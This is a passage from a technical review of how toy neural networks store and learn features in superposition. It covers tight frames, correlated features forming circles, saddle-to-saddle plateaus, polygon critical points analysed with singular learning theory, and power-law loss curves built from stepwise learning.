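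In this example, each column lies in one eigenspace. The paper proves that this must happen whenever the dimensionalities of all features add up to m and W has full rank. The proof uses another measure of each column's share of the space, the leverage score ℓ_i = W_iᵀF⁻¹W_i. The leverage scores always add up to m, and D_i never exceeds ℓ_i. If the D_i also add up to m, every D_i must equal its ℓ_i, which is possible only if the column is an eigenvector of F. The columns in each eigenspace then form a tight frame, and each has dimensionality ‖W_i‖²/λ, where λ is the eigenvalue of that eigenspace.

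This explains how groups of features can separate, but not why the groups are small. All 400 features could form a single tight frame across all 30 dimensions, each with dimensionality 30/400, and the theorem would still hold. The loss must therefore determine which tight frame the network learns. The number of features and dimensions doesn't always fix a tight frame's shape either. The cube and the square antiprism are both tight frames of eight features in three dimensions, with eigenvalue 8/3, so the paper also compares the symmetry of the dot products with that of known shapes.

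The main assumption is that the features use all the available capacity. The paper tests this on 3,200 trained networks with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions (m), and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The dimensionalities added up to approximately m throughout, though the total fell slightly short when features were very sparse, because some features spread over several eigenspaces. A further theorem limits this effect. If the total is within 1% of m, features whose dimensionality is at least 10% below their leverage score can hold at most 10% of the capacity.

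The check is weaker evidence that training has organized the features when the network is narrow. If 1,024 columns of equal length point in random directions in 16 dimensions, their dimensionalities already add up to about 99% of 16. In 512 dimensions they add up to only about 67% of 512, so a total near the maximum is much better evidence in wider networks.

To connect these end states to training, *Spectral Superposition* follows the matrix of dot products M = WᵀW under gradient flow:

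dM/dt = −(MΦ + ΦM)

Here Φ is the symmetrized gradient of the loss with respect to M. If Φ doesn't mix the eigenspaces of M, they stop rotating and features no longer move between them. The paper calls this a spectral fixed point. It shows that tight frames are spectral fixed points if all features are equally sparse and arranged symmetrically enough that M and Φ commute (MΦ = ΦM). The eigenvalues can still change at such a point, so a shape may keep growing or shrinking.

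*Spectral Superposition* labels this result "stability" in its appendix, but the proof doesn't show that an arrangement returns to its shape after a small disturbance. The paper calls the tight frames stable fixed points when outlining the argument, but later presents their stability under gradient descent as a hypothesis. A tight frame can be a fixed point without being stable, as the triangle with a neglected fourth feature shows. If the fourth column is exactly zero, the triangle is a tight frame that uses both dimensions, and it can stay as it is. But if the fourth column has even a tiny length, it will usually grow and break up the triangle. The paper also includes plots labelled "Jump" for networks with between 96 and 256 hidden dimensions, but doesn't analyse them, so they add little to the evidence from 2022.

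### Correlations can replace polygons with circles

Real features rarely occur independently. Elhage and colleagues had already found that correlation can work against superposition. They trained networks with two hidden dimensions on three pairs of correlated features. At densities up to about 0.05, the six features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As density increased, the pairs merged one by one, each into a single direction. Above a density of about 0.5, the solution was equivalent to PCA.

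Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that interference between correlated features can be useful. If "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, a network can use one word to help reconstruct the other. They call this constructive interference, and it favours placing related features close together, whereas in the Thomson analogy features repel each other.

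The first test of this used twelve features whose correlations followed a cycle, so that neighbours tended to occur together. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, matching the PCA solution of a network without a ReLU. With six to ten dimensions, it stored them as antipodal pairs, which need at least six dimensions to fit twelve features. With twelve dimensions, every feature had its own.

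Prieto and colleagues then trained the toy model on text from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The features are still known in advance, which is the main advantage of the toy model, but they now have the correlations and frequencies of real language. With 200 hidden dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

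Weight decay has this effect because sharing needs much less weight. Representing features separately takes a squared length of about 1 per feature, while the PCA solution takes a total of only m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the difference is up to fiftyfold.

The months of the year formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they tend to appear with. Researchers have found similar circles in language models. The regular polygons formed by independent features don't explain the order of the months in these circles. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so the network didn't need the ReLU to separate them.

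Both mechanisms can operate on the same word. The network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word in the input. In real passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction 81% of the time. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal. In a test at 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one.

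These results make column length and dimensionality, which work well as measurements for independent features, harder to interpret when features are correlated. Suppose twelve features form a PCA circle in two dimensions, and each column has a squared length of 1/6 and a dimensionality of 1/6. If the data vary in only two dimensions, the network reconstructs all twelve features perfectly, even though values this low would usually suggest that the features are barely represented. A fully trained network may therefore have short columns and heavy overlap when its features are correlated.

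Correlations also affect whether separate training runs produce the same arrangement. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten classifiers for each setting and compared the angles between their class directions, with a score of 1 meaning perfect agreement. With 30 uncorrelated classes in 10 dimensions, the average score was 0.17. It rose to 0.26 when the classes were correlated in pairs and to 0.88 under what the paper calls global correlation. So the data largely determine which features end up next to each other when correlations are strong, but not when features are independent.

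Prieto and colleagues caution that they have no complete theory of when each mechanism dominates. They also show that circles can arise without correlated inputs if a task requires the network to represent a continuous quantity such as an angle. Their experiments suggest that the linear stage at the start of the six-feature run need not be temporary, since a network with few dimensions or strong weight decay can end training in a similar state. They compared networks of different widths rather than successive checkpoints of one network, so it is still unknown whether a wide network arranges the months in a circle before separating them.

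## Why the loss stalls and then drops

In several of the runs described so far, the loss stayed almost flat for a while and then fell suddenly. The usual explanation is that the weights had come close to a critical point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so near a critical point the weights barely move and the loss plateaus.

### Waiting near a saddle

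A critical point can be a minimum, from which no small change lowers the loss, or a saddle, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Gradient descent can leave a saddle, but slowly. Let z be the distance from the saddle along a direction in which the loss falls, and let μ measure how sharply the loss curves downwards. Close to the saddle,

L ≈ L₀ − ½μz²

dz/dt = μz, so z(t) = z₀e^(μt)

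The distance from the saddle grows exponentially, but the fall in the loss depends on its square. With μ = 1 and z₀ = 0.001, z reaches 0.1 after 4.6 time units and 1 after 6.9. So two-thirds of the way through that time, the loss has fallen by only 1% of the eventual drop. In the directions where the loss rises, gradient descent pulls the weights back towards the saddle, so they can leave only along the few directions where it falls. The flat start of an isolated feature is the simplest example, with the saddle at a column length of zero.

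After leaving one saddle, training may approach another with a lower loss and stall again. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) derives it for linear networks with small starting weights of size ρ. The network stays near each saddle for a time of order log(1/ρ), then moves to the next in a time of order one. It learns stronger patterns first, as in Saxe and colleagues' analysis. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) points out that the final model lacks any component that has not emerged by the time training stops.

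The theory is less complete for nonlinear networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) reports that experiments had shown several successive plateaus in deep ReLU networks, but that earlier proofs for deep nonlinear networks treated them as equivalent to linear ones. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) says that a proof covering all of training is an open problem, especially for deeper networks. The toy model is small enough that researchers can find its critical points directly and check whether training stalls there.

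### Regular polygons as critical points

Chen and colleagues did this mainly for six equally important features in two hidden dimensions. Each example has exactly one active feature, which is equally likely to be any of the six and has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This is the limit of very rare features, leaving out the empty inputs. The data is simple enough that they could write down an exact formula for the expected loss and find weights at which its gradient is zero.

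Many of these critical points are regular polygons. In a k-gon, k columns of equal length point to the corners of a regular polygon and have the same bias, while the other columns have length zero and negative biases. Chen and colleagues proved that k-gons with four to eight corners are critical points. They checked larger polygons with up to 203 corners, leaving out multiples of four, and found none that satisfied the equations.

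| Polygon | Column length | Bias | Smallest feature value that produces an output | Interference with a neighbour when the feature's value is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5-gon | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 6-gon | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The last two columns follow from the lengths and biases. The negative bias that removes interference also removes weak signals, so in the hexagon the network outputs zero for any feature with a value below about 0.35.

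With six features, the 4-gon and 5-gon leave some features out, and each of these can be either silent or averaged. A silent feature has a negative bias and a short or zero-length column, so its output is always zero. An averaged feature has a zero-length column and a bias of 1/12, so its output is always 1/12. This is the feature's average value, because it is active one time in six with a mean of 1/2 when active. Each plus sign in the paper's labels stands for one averaged feature, so the 5⁺-gon is a pentagon whose sixth feature is averaged.

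The 4-gons have a further variant, marked with minus signs, in which a corner of the square has a negative bias larger in magnitude than its squared length. The column still points to that corner, but its ReLU always outputs zero, so a 4⁻-gon represents only three features. Chen and colleagues list 18 families of critical points for six features in two dimensions.

When one feature is active at a time, a represented feature in a 4-gon adds nothing to the loss. A silent feature adds 1/18, or 0.0556, and an averaged feature adds 1/18 − 1/144, or 0.0486. The plain 4-gon has two silent features, so its loss is 2/18, or 0.111. The 1/144 difference between silent and averaged features also accounts for the gap between the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon in the next table.

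### The local learning coefficient

The loss at a plateau shows how well the network fits the data, but not how precisely the weights have to be set. The local learning coefficient λ measures this precision. The weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value fill a volume that shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero. If the loss rises quadratically in d directions and is flat in the rest, then λ = d/2. A lower λ means more of the nearby settings work almost equally well, so the solution is simpler in this sense.

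The network has 18 parameters, with two weights and one bias for each of six features. Rotating all six weight vectors together never changes the loss, so the loss can rise in at most 17 independent directions.

| Critical point | Loss | Flat directions | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 1 for rotation, 3 for the sixth feature | 14/2 = 7 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 1 for rotation | 17/2 = 8.5 |
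| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 1 for rotation | 17/2 = 8.5 |

In the 5-gon, the silent feature's bias can take any negative value and the two weights in its column can vary slightly without changing any output. Turning the 5-gon into a hexagon fixes all three parameters, so λ rises by 3/2. The 5⁺-gon also fixes them, with both weights at zero and the bias at 1/12, so it has the same λ as the hexagon even though it represents one fewer feature.

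This counting works for these three arrangements but not for the 4-gons, where the loss curves differently depending on the direction of approach. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated λ for the 4-gons. Their estimator starts a noisy random walk at the chosen weights, keeps it nearby, and measures how much the loss rises on average. The estimates for the 5-gon, 5⁺-gon and 6-gon were 7.7, 9.9 and 9.0, all somewhat above the exact values. At high-loss critical points, the walk sometimes moved to a different arrangement with a lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. The order of the estimates is more reliable than their size.

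### Two training experiments

Chen and colleagues then trained the network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples. In the first experiment, they started each run at a 4-gon with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.01) added to the weights. They chose these starting points so that runs would pass through high-loss critical points early, which made transitions easier to observe. They trained for 4,500 passes through 1,000 examples, with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. Seven of the runs from 30 random seeds had a transition, and an appendix shows them all.

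The second experiment had 400 runs, each making 5,000 passes through a training set of the same size. Each run started from weights sampled from the Bayesian posterior for 100 examples, a distribution explained below. The loss curves again had plateaus, and their heights matched the calculated losses of the critical points.

A transition here means that a run moves from near one critical point to near another without stopping at a third. Chen and colleagues report four chains of transitions. The table adds the number of features in each state and the losses calculated from those numbers.

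| Chain | Represented | Averaged | Silent | Loss | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 1 → 2 → 3 | 2 → 1 → 0 | 3 → 3 → 3 | 0.264 → 0.215 → 0.167 | 1.9 → 2.1 → 3.0 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 1 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 4 → 4 | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.6 → 1.7 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 2 → 3 → 4 | 2 → 1 → 0 | 2 → 2 → 2 | 0.208 → 0.160 → 0.111 | 2.6 → 3.4 → 5.3 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺ | 3 → 4 → 5 → 5 | 2 → 1 → 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 → 1 → 0 | 0.153 → 0.104 → 0.069 → 0.062 | 4.1 → 5.8 → 7.7 → 9.9 |

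Each drop in the loss comes with a rise in the estimated λ. Chen and colleagues call the two curves "opposing staircases".

In every transition except the last, the number of represented features rises by one, the number of averaged features falls by one, and the number of silent features stays the same. This fits the earlier point that a negative bias can stop a neglected feature from growing. An averaged feature always has a positive output, so its column can still respond to the data. The number of silent features at the start therefore limits how many features these runs represent later.

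A short calculation shows that when an averaged feature's column has zero length, the gradient on it is 1/72 times the sum of all the other columns. The column therefore starts to grow in the direction opposite to that sum. In a 4⁺⁻-gon whose silent corner is shorter than the others, the sum points away from that corner, so the averaged feature's column grows toward it. An arrangement like this is strictly a critical point only if the silent columns make this sum zero, although the paper allows them a range of lengths. The gradient is small enough to produce a plateau either way.

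In the 4⁺-gon, the four corners cancel, so the first push disappears. If the corners stay fixed, a very short fifth column shrinks, because the interference it causes outweighs the benefit of representing the feature. The loss falls only once the column is long enough for the ReLU to remove some of that interference. Runs that go from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon therefore probably rely on the randomness of the batches or the unevenness of a finite training set. So some plateaus in this model are not saddles with a smooth way down.

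### How the number of examples changes the favoured polygon

The Bayesian posterior assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, based on a prior distribution and on how well the weights fit the N examples. It does not involve a training path. One can then ask how much of the total probability lies near each polygon.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, answers this with a quantity called the free energy. The region with the lowest free energy has the largest share of the posterior. For a region around a critical point,

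F ≈ N·L + λ·log N + c

The first term measures fit, because the likelihood of N examples falls exponentially with N times the loss. The second measures the volume of weights that fit the data almost equally well. With N examples, these are weights whose losses differ by less than about 1/N, and their volume shrinks as N^(−λ). The constant c includes the effect of the prior. With few examples, a simple arrangement can have the lower free energy despite its higher loss. As N grows, the first term outgrows the second, and the better-fitting arrangement comes to have the lower free energy.

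For the 5-gon and the 6-gon, the losses differ by 0.02055 and the values of λ by 1.5. The two leading terms alone would put the switch where 0.02055·N = 1.5·log N, at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues predict 601 because they include the prior, a Gaussian centred on zero that penalizes large weights. The hexagon has longer columns and more negative biases, which raises its free energy by 2.75 relative to the pentagon:

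0.02055·N = 1.5·log N + 2.75

The constant therefore changes the prediction by more than a third. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the same theory to simple computer programs, also warns that lower-order terms can matter and treats λ as a starting point.

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which takes a long random walk through the weights. For each value of N, they ran six chains on each of ten datasets. They classified each sample by the number of corners in the outline of its columns and the number of positive biases. The most common arrangement switched from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples.

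The prediction agrees well with the samples, but the paper's formulas are inconsistent. The printed likelihood contains a factor of one half that is missing from the loss used in the prediction. Including it would move the predicted switch to about 1,300 examples. The samples fit the version without the factor, so the error is probably in the text and not in the experiment.

Chen and colleagues found a similar switch from the 4-gon to the 5-gon with only five features. The theory also correctly predicted that the 4⁺-gon would never be the most common arrangement in that case, even though its loss is lower than the 4-gon's. They warn that with six features and fewer than about 400 examples, many samples lie far from any known critical point and the classification becomes unreliable. At 4,000 examples the sampling failed because most chains got stuck near their starting arrangement.

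### From the posterior to training

The same polygons appear both as critical points where training stalls and as the centres of regions that hold most of the posterior. The posterior shifts between these regions as the number of examples, N, grows, whereas a training run uses a fixed dataset throughout. Training therefore may not move through the polygons in the same order as the posterior.

Chen and colleagues say there is no necessary relation between the two kinds of transition. They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that whenever training moves from one arrangement to another, the posterior switches between the same two arrangements at some number of examples. Under this hypothesis, the posterior can also switch without training making the same move.

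The hypothesis can be tested because it requires the two free energies to cross. If a transition lowered both the loss and λ, and the constant terms were equal, the new arrangement would have the lower free energy at every N and the posterior would never switch. So λ should usually rise when the loss drops, as it did in every transition Chen and colleagues observed. After including the constants, they concluded that all the observed transitions probably have counterparts in the posterior, except 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ and 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻, where the evidence was inconclusive.

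Some of the other counterparts are also uncertain. For the step from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon, the paper assumes that λ rises by 2 and predicts a switch at about 380 examples. But its estimate of λ for the 4⁺-gon, 5.76, implies a rise of 1.24 and a switch at about 240. Both switch points fall in the range where the posterior samples were hard to classify.

The clearest switch in the posterior, from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, never appeared in training. Both training experiments used 1,000 examples, enough for the 6-gon to have the largest share of the posterior, yet none of the four chains ends there. This is because the 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon are all local minima, apart from their flat directions, so small downhill steps cannot lead from either of the first two to the 6-gon. Chen and colleagues suggest that the random variation in SGD could still produce the transition, but with a low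 probability at each step. The missing transition doesn't refute the hypothesis that transitions in training have counterparts in the posterior, since the converse need not hold. But it does mean that knowing which arrangement dominates the posterior is not enough to predict where a run will end.

The starting points also weaken the inference. The first experiment began near the critical points it was meant to detect, and the second began at weights drawn from the posterior. Neither shows how often runs that start from ordinary small random weights reach the same plateaus, or in what order.

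The rise in λ is also weaker evidence for a Bayesian mechanism than it appears. Representing another feature usually fixes a column and a bias that were previously free, which raises λ whatever caused the feature to form. If training reduces the loss by adding features one at a time, we would expect the loss to fall in steps as λ rises in steps, even without any connection to the posterior.

### Later tests

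In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested the stronger claim that the change in free energy also determines how long a transition takes. The idea comes from chemistry, where a reaction's rate depends exponentially on its activation energy. He trained 60 toy models for 4,500 iterations each and estimated λ at 100 checkpoints. He counted a stretch of training as a transition if the smoothed loss fell by at least 10% of its total decrease over the run.

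Lakkapragada's results depended on how he detected the transitions. The fitted line relating free-energy change to the logarithm of transition time sloped upwards when he used smoothing and downwards when he used a cruder method. The transition times also fell into three clusters, which he thinks may have come partly from the detection method. He calls the experiment inconclusive. Another problem is that he compared only the two states themselves, whereas in chemistry the rate depends on the height of the barrier between them. He lists estimating the barrier as future work.

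*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) covers a different kind of jump, called grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to perform well on new ones. The networks learned addition modulo a prime number, and λ was lower for the general solution than for the memorized one. Both solutions have almost no training loss, so there is no tradeoff between simplicity and fit, and the simpler solution should hold more of the posterior once N is large. Cullen and colleagues separate the question of which solution the posterior favours from the question of when SGD reaches it, and say explicitly that the number of examples should not be equated with training time.

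λ can fall in the toy model of superposition too. In the six-feature run from *Dead-Direction Signatures*, the estimated λ dropped by a factor of 3.3 across the main transition, the opposite of the rising steps that Chen and colleagues found. The two results are hard to compare directly. *Dead-Direction Signatures* used the Adam optimizer and gave the features unequal importance. Its "before" measurement was also taken at step 0, when the weights were still at their starting values and not on a plateau near a critical point. The estimated λ of an untrained network has no clear meaning as the complexity of a solution, so this drop doesn't contradict the counts for the polygons. But a researcher who saw only a rise or fall in the estimate could not tell from its direction whether the network had gained a feature.

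## Many features of unequal frequency

Most of the experiments so far used equally frequent features. In language, by contrast, a few words are very common and most are rare, roughly following a power law. This raises the question of whether a network learns features of unequal frequency one after another or all together, and whether we can tell which from the total loss.

### When separate jumps merge

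Under the growth law for an isolated feature, the time a feature takes to reach a given strength is proportional to 1/p, where p is its frequency. A feature whose column starts with a squared length of 0.001 reaches 10% strength at time 3.5/p and 90% at 6.8/p. A rare feature therefore starts to rise later than a common one and takes longer to finish. For two features to rise separately, the second must still be below 10% when the first passes 90%, which requires the first to be at least 1.93 times as frequent as the second.

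Suppose the frequency of feature i is proportional to i^(−1.1). The first feature is 2.14 times as frequent as the second, so their rises are separate. The second is only 1.56 times as frequent as the third, so their rises overlap, and rarer features overlap even more. When feature 100 reaches 90%, about 80 rarer features are between 10% and 90%. Each feature still follows an S-curve, but the total loss falls smoothly.

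Smaller starting weights delay each feature's rise without making it wider, so the rises overlap less. But the gaps between them grow only logarithmically as the starting weights shrink. To keep each of the first ten features separate from the next, the starting squared length would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁸.

In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) derive the same kind of condition for skills instead of features, and call the result stage-like training. Each skill consists of determining whether three particular bits out of 32 contain an odd or even number of ones, and extra control bits indicate which skill an example needs. In their simplified model, each skill's strength is a product of two weights and follows an S-curve at a rate proportional to the skill's frequency.

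They then trained an ordinary two-layer network on five skills whose frequencies fell as k^(−1.6). After fitting one constant to a network trained on a single skill, they could predict when the skills would emerge in the five-skill network. The fitted constant corresponds to growth 22 times slower than in the simplified model, because a real network must first learn which bits matter. This is good evidence that the growth law can still predict timing in a network that learns its own features. However, each example involves only one skill, so the experiment doesn't test interference between skills that are active together.

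### Learning without a bottleneck

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* compares networks with and without superposition. The data contain 1,024 features, and the frequency of feature i is proportional to i^(−a), scaled so that one feature is active on average. A student network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed teacher, which multiplies feature i by i^(−b). A larger b makes rare features matter less.

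In the version without superposition, the student has a separate adjustable weight s_i for each feature. It has no ReLU, no bias and no hidden bottleneck. With p_i = i^(−a) and the learning rate absorbed into the time t, gradient flow gives

ds_i/dt = (p_i/3)(i^(−b) − s_i)

L(t) = (1/6) Σ_i i^(−(a+2b)) exp(−(2/3) t i^(−a))

The exponential is close to 0 for common features, which the student has already learned, and close to 1 for rare ones, which it has hardly begun to learn. The boundary is where the exponent equals −1, at rank i_c = (2t/3)^(1/a). Nearly all the remaining loss comes from features beyond this boundary, so one can replace the sum with an integral:

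L(t) ∝ ∫ from i_c to ∞ of i^(−(a+2b)) di ∝ i_c^(1−a−2b) ∝ t^(−(a+2b−1)/a)

This requires a + 2b > 1. For a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so halving the loss requires training for about 2,000 (2¹¹) times as long.

The paper describes this as a travelling front that moves from common features to rare ones. At t = 1,000, the student had learned about 400 of the 1,024 features, and the paper describes the rest as still at their starting values. But the formula gives a much more gradual front. For a = 1.1 and b = 0, it puts feature 100 at 88% of its final strength at t = 1,000, feature 400 at 37% and feature 1,000 at 15%. All the features start growing at once, and the rare ones grow slowly because they seldom occur, not because the common ones must be learned first.

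The front would be sharper if the features followed the growth law. At any moment in this model, the rank at which features have reached 10% is about 16 times the rank at which they have reached 90%. For S-curves that start at 0.001, the ratio is only 1.8. Yet at b = 0 the two models have the same loss exponent. In both, the share of a feature's loss that remains depends only on p_i t, and substituting i = z t^(1/a) in the sum gives the exponent (a − 1)/a whatever the shape of each feature's curve. Nam and colleagues obtain the same exponent from their S-curves. We therefore can't tell from a total loss that falls as t^(−0.09) whether the individual features jumped or grew gradually.

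The value of 0.09 also assumes an infinite list of features. With a = 1.1, features beyond the 1,024th would contribute almost half of the initial loss. Without them, the formula's loss falls by a factor of 3.7 between t = 100 and t = 1,000, whereas t^(−0.09) falls by a factor of only 1.2. Scaling the frequencies to sum to 1, which the formula omits, reduces the 3.7 to 2.2. Nam and colleagues found a similar deviation even with 50,000 skills. They show that the missing tail acts roughly like a constant subtracted from the loss, so a fit with a constant term can still recover the predicted exponent.

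### Learning through a random bottleneck

In the version with superposition, the student has to pass the features through m dimensions, with m smaller than 1,024:

y = ReLU(WᵀBWx + bias)

W has a fixed, random column of length 1 for each feature. Training changes only the biases and B, an m × m weight matrix. In the middle of training, the loss fell roughly as 1/t for every tested combination of a and b and for students with 128, 256 and 512 dimensions. During this period, doubling the training time therefore roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on time.

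At t = 1,000, the student with a bottleneck was learning all 1,024 features in parallel, and their losses stayed close to each other as they fell. Its total loss was lower than that of the student without a bottleneck, because its many small errors added up to less than the other student's full error on hundreds of unlearned features.

This happens because the features share the weights in B, so each entry of B receives gradients from both common and rare features. Without the bottleneck, only feature i can change s_i, so s_i is rarely updated when feature i is rare. The paper supports this explanation with a calculation for a linear student, in which random columns average out the differences in frequency and all of B converges at a single rate.

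That calculation is only a partial explanation. A single rate would make the error shrink exponentially rather than as 1/t, and the paper says the exponent near 1 appears only with the ReLU and bias. The averaging is also imperfect in any one network. With a = 1.1, the most common feature accounts for 18% of all activations, so the direction of its column still receives a much stronger signal than most others. The exponent near 1 is an empirical result, and the paper does not establish its origin.

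The paper calls the faster learning a universal acceleration of up to ten times. The tenfold figure compares the exponent near 1 with 0.09 and applies to a = 1.1 and b = 0. At b = 0.5, the formula without superposition already gives an exponent of exactly 1 for every a, so superposition doesn't increase it. The comparison changes the ReLU, the bias and the random mixing along with the width, so it doesn't show that the bottleneck alone causes the difference.

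The advantage is also temporary. A student with a bottleneck eventually stops improving at a nonzero loss, while the student without one can reduce its loss to zero. For widths m from 32 to 512, the final loss fell approximately as m^(−1.3), so doubling the width reduced it by a factor of about 2.5.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found a related contrast in how the final loss depends on network width. Under strong superposition, the loss was close to a power law in width whatever the feature frequencies. Under weak superposition, it followed a power law only if the frequencies did, because most of the loss came from features the network left out. Both papers find that superposition makes the loss less sensitive to feature frequencies, but only the paper discussed above measures this during training.

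### When the directions are learned too

Parallel learning is consistent with features forming one at a time, because the two results are about different weights. When W is fixed, every feature has a fixed, full-length direction from the start, and learning a feature means adjusting B until the student gives the right output for it. In the toy model of superposition, the network learns W, and a feature forms when its column grows and turns.

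The toy model has no shared table like B to even out the frequencies. Other features can rotate a rare feature's column by interfering with it, but feature benefit lengthens the column only when the feature itself is active. So rare features should still form later than common ones as long as interference is weak. Interference could change the order, for instance by leaving a rare feature no room to grow.

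*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* includes one experiment with learnable embeddings, at a = 1.1 and b = 0. The exponents were 1.08, 0.99 and 0.99 for students with 128, 256 and 512 dimensions, almost the same as with fixed embeddings. Learning the embeddings lowered the loss, which was around 0.01, by about 0.001. So the fast fall in the total loss does not depend on keeping W fixed.

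This result doesn't rule out one-at-a-time formation, because the paper gives only the total loss for these runs, and separate jumps can add up to a smooth total. The student also still has the shared table B. If the learnable columns start near full length, as the fixed ones do, the network skips the slow early growth that produces S-curves. A direct test would start the toy model with short columns and unequal frequencies, and record every column as it grows.

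*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) analyses theoretically how a student network learns the directions of a teacher network's neurons without superposition. The teacher's directions are all at right angles, but some neurons contribute more to its output than others. The student finds each direction after a plateau, which is longer for neurons that contribute less. When the contributions follow a power law, the separate learning curves add up to a power-law loss. A network can therefore learn its directions at different times and still have a smooth loss curve, at least when the directions don't interfere.

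### Jumps under a smooth loss curve

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small jumps. The calculations above show that this is possible, but a smooth curve is not evidence for it. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) lists three mechanisms that produce power-law learning curves with indistinguishable shapes: differences between learners, a power-law spectrum of errors, and a long tail of rare situations. It also shows that a mixture of exponential curves, which have no jumps, can produce a power law.

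A language model's loss may even follow a power law without any power law in the data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, trace one to softmax, the function that turns a model's output scores into probabilities, and to the cross-entropy loss used to train it. To give one word a probability near 1, a model has to make the differences between its scores large. If β is the typical size of the scores, then while β is large but still far below its target, the loss is proportional to 1/β and its gradient to 1/β². Under gradient flow,

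dβ/dt ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ t^(1/3) and L ∝ t^(−1/3)

They tested this on checkpoints of the Pythia models. After subtracting a constant for the loss that longer training can't remove, they found exponents close to 1/3 for every model size, and OLMo models behaved similarly. They measured time by summing the learning rate over training steps rather than by counting the steps.

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* suggests that its fast 1/t learning may matter for large language models. The Pythia results are evidence against applying its exponent directly to them. The paper's toy student minimizes squared error, whereas language models use softmax and cross-entropy, which could slow the fall in the loss even if superposition speeds up some of the underlying learning.

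Checking whether a smooth loss curve contains jumps requires breaking down the total loss. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and evaluated it on the same validation text throughout. A typical token's loss stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short stretch of training and then settled on a lower plateau. A given token's loss tended to drop at similar times in runs with different random seeds.

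Wang and colleagues fitted an S-curve to each token's loss and recorded the time of its main drop. The number of drops declined over training, roughly as a power law. The researchers then replaced every token's drop with one average shape and kept only the measured times. This reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell, so the shape of its curve depended mainly on when tokens were learned.

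They also used the learning times to change training. When training a smaller model, they gave more weight to text containing many tokens that a reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The validation loss then fell 11% faster.

This is much stronger evidence for hidden steps than the shape of the total loss, but the steps are in the model's predictions and may not correspond to steps in its features. A token's loss may drop because the model gained a feature, because it combined existing ones in a new way, or because its output scores changed. Fitting an S-curve also assumes one main transition, so it can miss several smaller ones.

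The results don't confirm the growth law's timing either. In Wang and colleagues' formula, early and late drops have the same shape and width. Under the growth law, late rises are wider, in proportion to 1/p. Both can produce a smooth total loss, so telling them apart would require measuring the width of each token's drop.

### Slow learning mistaken for superposition

Rare features can also make a network that has not finished training appear to use superposition. In the replication by Bal described earlier, networks with a dimension for every feature seemed to use superposition after 1,500 steps but not after 8,000.

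The growth law suggests why the number of training steps mattered so much. If learning time scales as 1/p, we can measure progress by p times the number of steps. After 1,500 steps, this product is 75 for features with p = 0.05, and about 8% of them seemed superposed. For features with p = 0.01 it is only 15, and about 82% seemed superposed. After 8,000 steps, the product for these rarer features is 80, close to the 75 for the more common ones, and none seemed superposed. The agreement is encouraging, but two sparsities are a weak test, and the optimizer could change the scaling.

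The way superposition was measured also explains why unfinished features look superposed rather than absent. Bal counted a feature as superposed if its dimensionality was between 0.1 and 0.9. Twenty columns of length 1 that point in random directions in 20 dimensions have an average dimensionality of about 0.5, almost the same as each feature in an antipodal pair. If the columns reach full length before they become orthogonal, the measurement can't distinguish leftover randomness from a learned arrangement.

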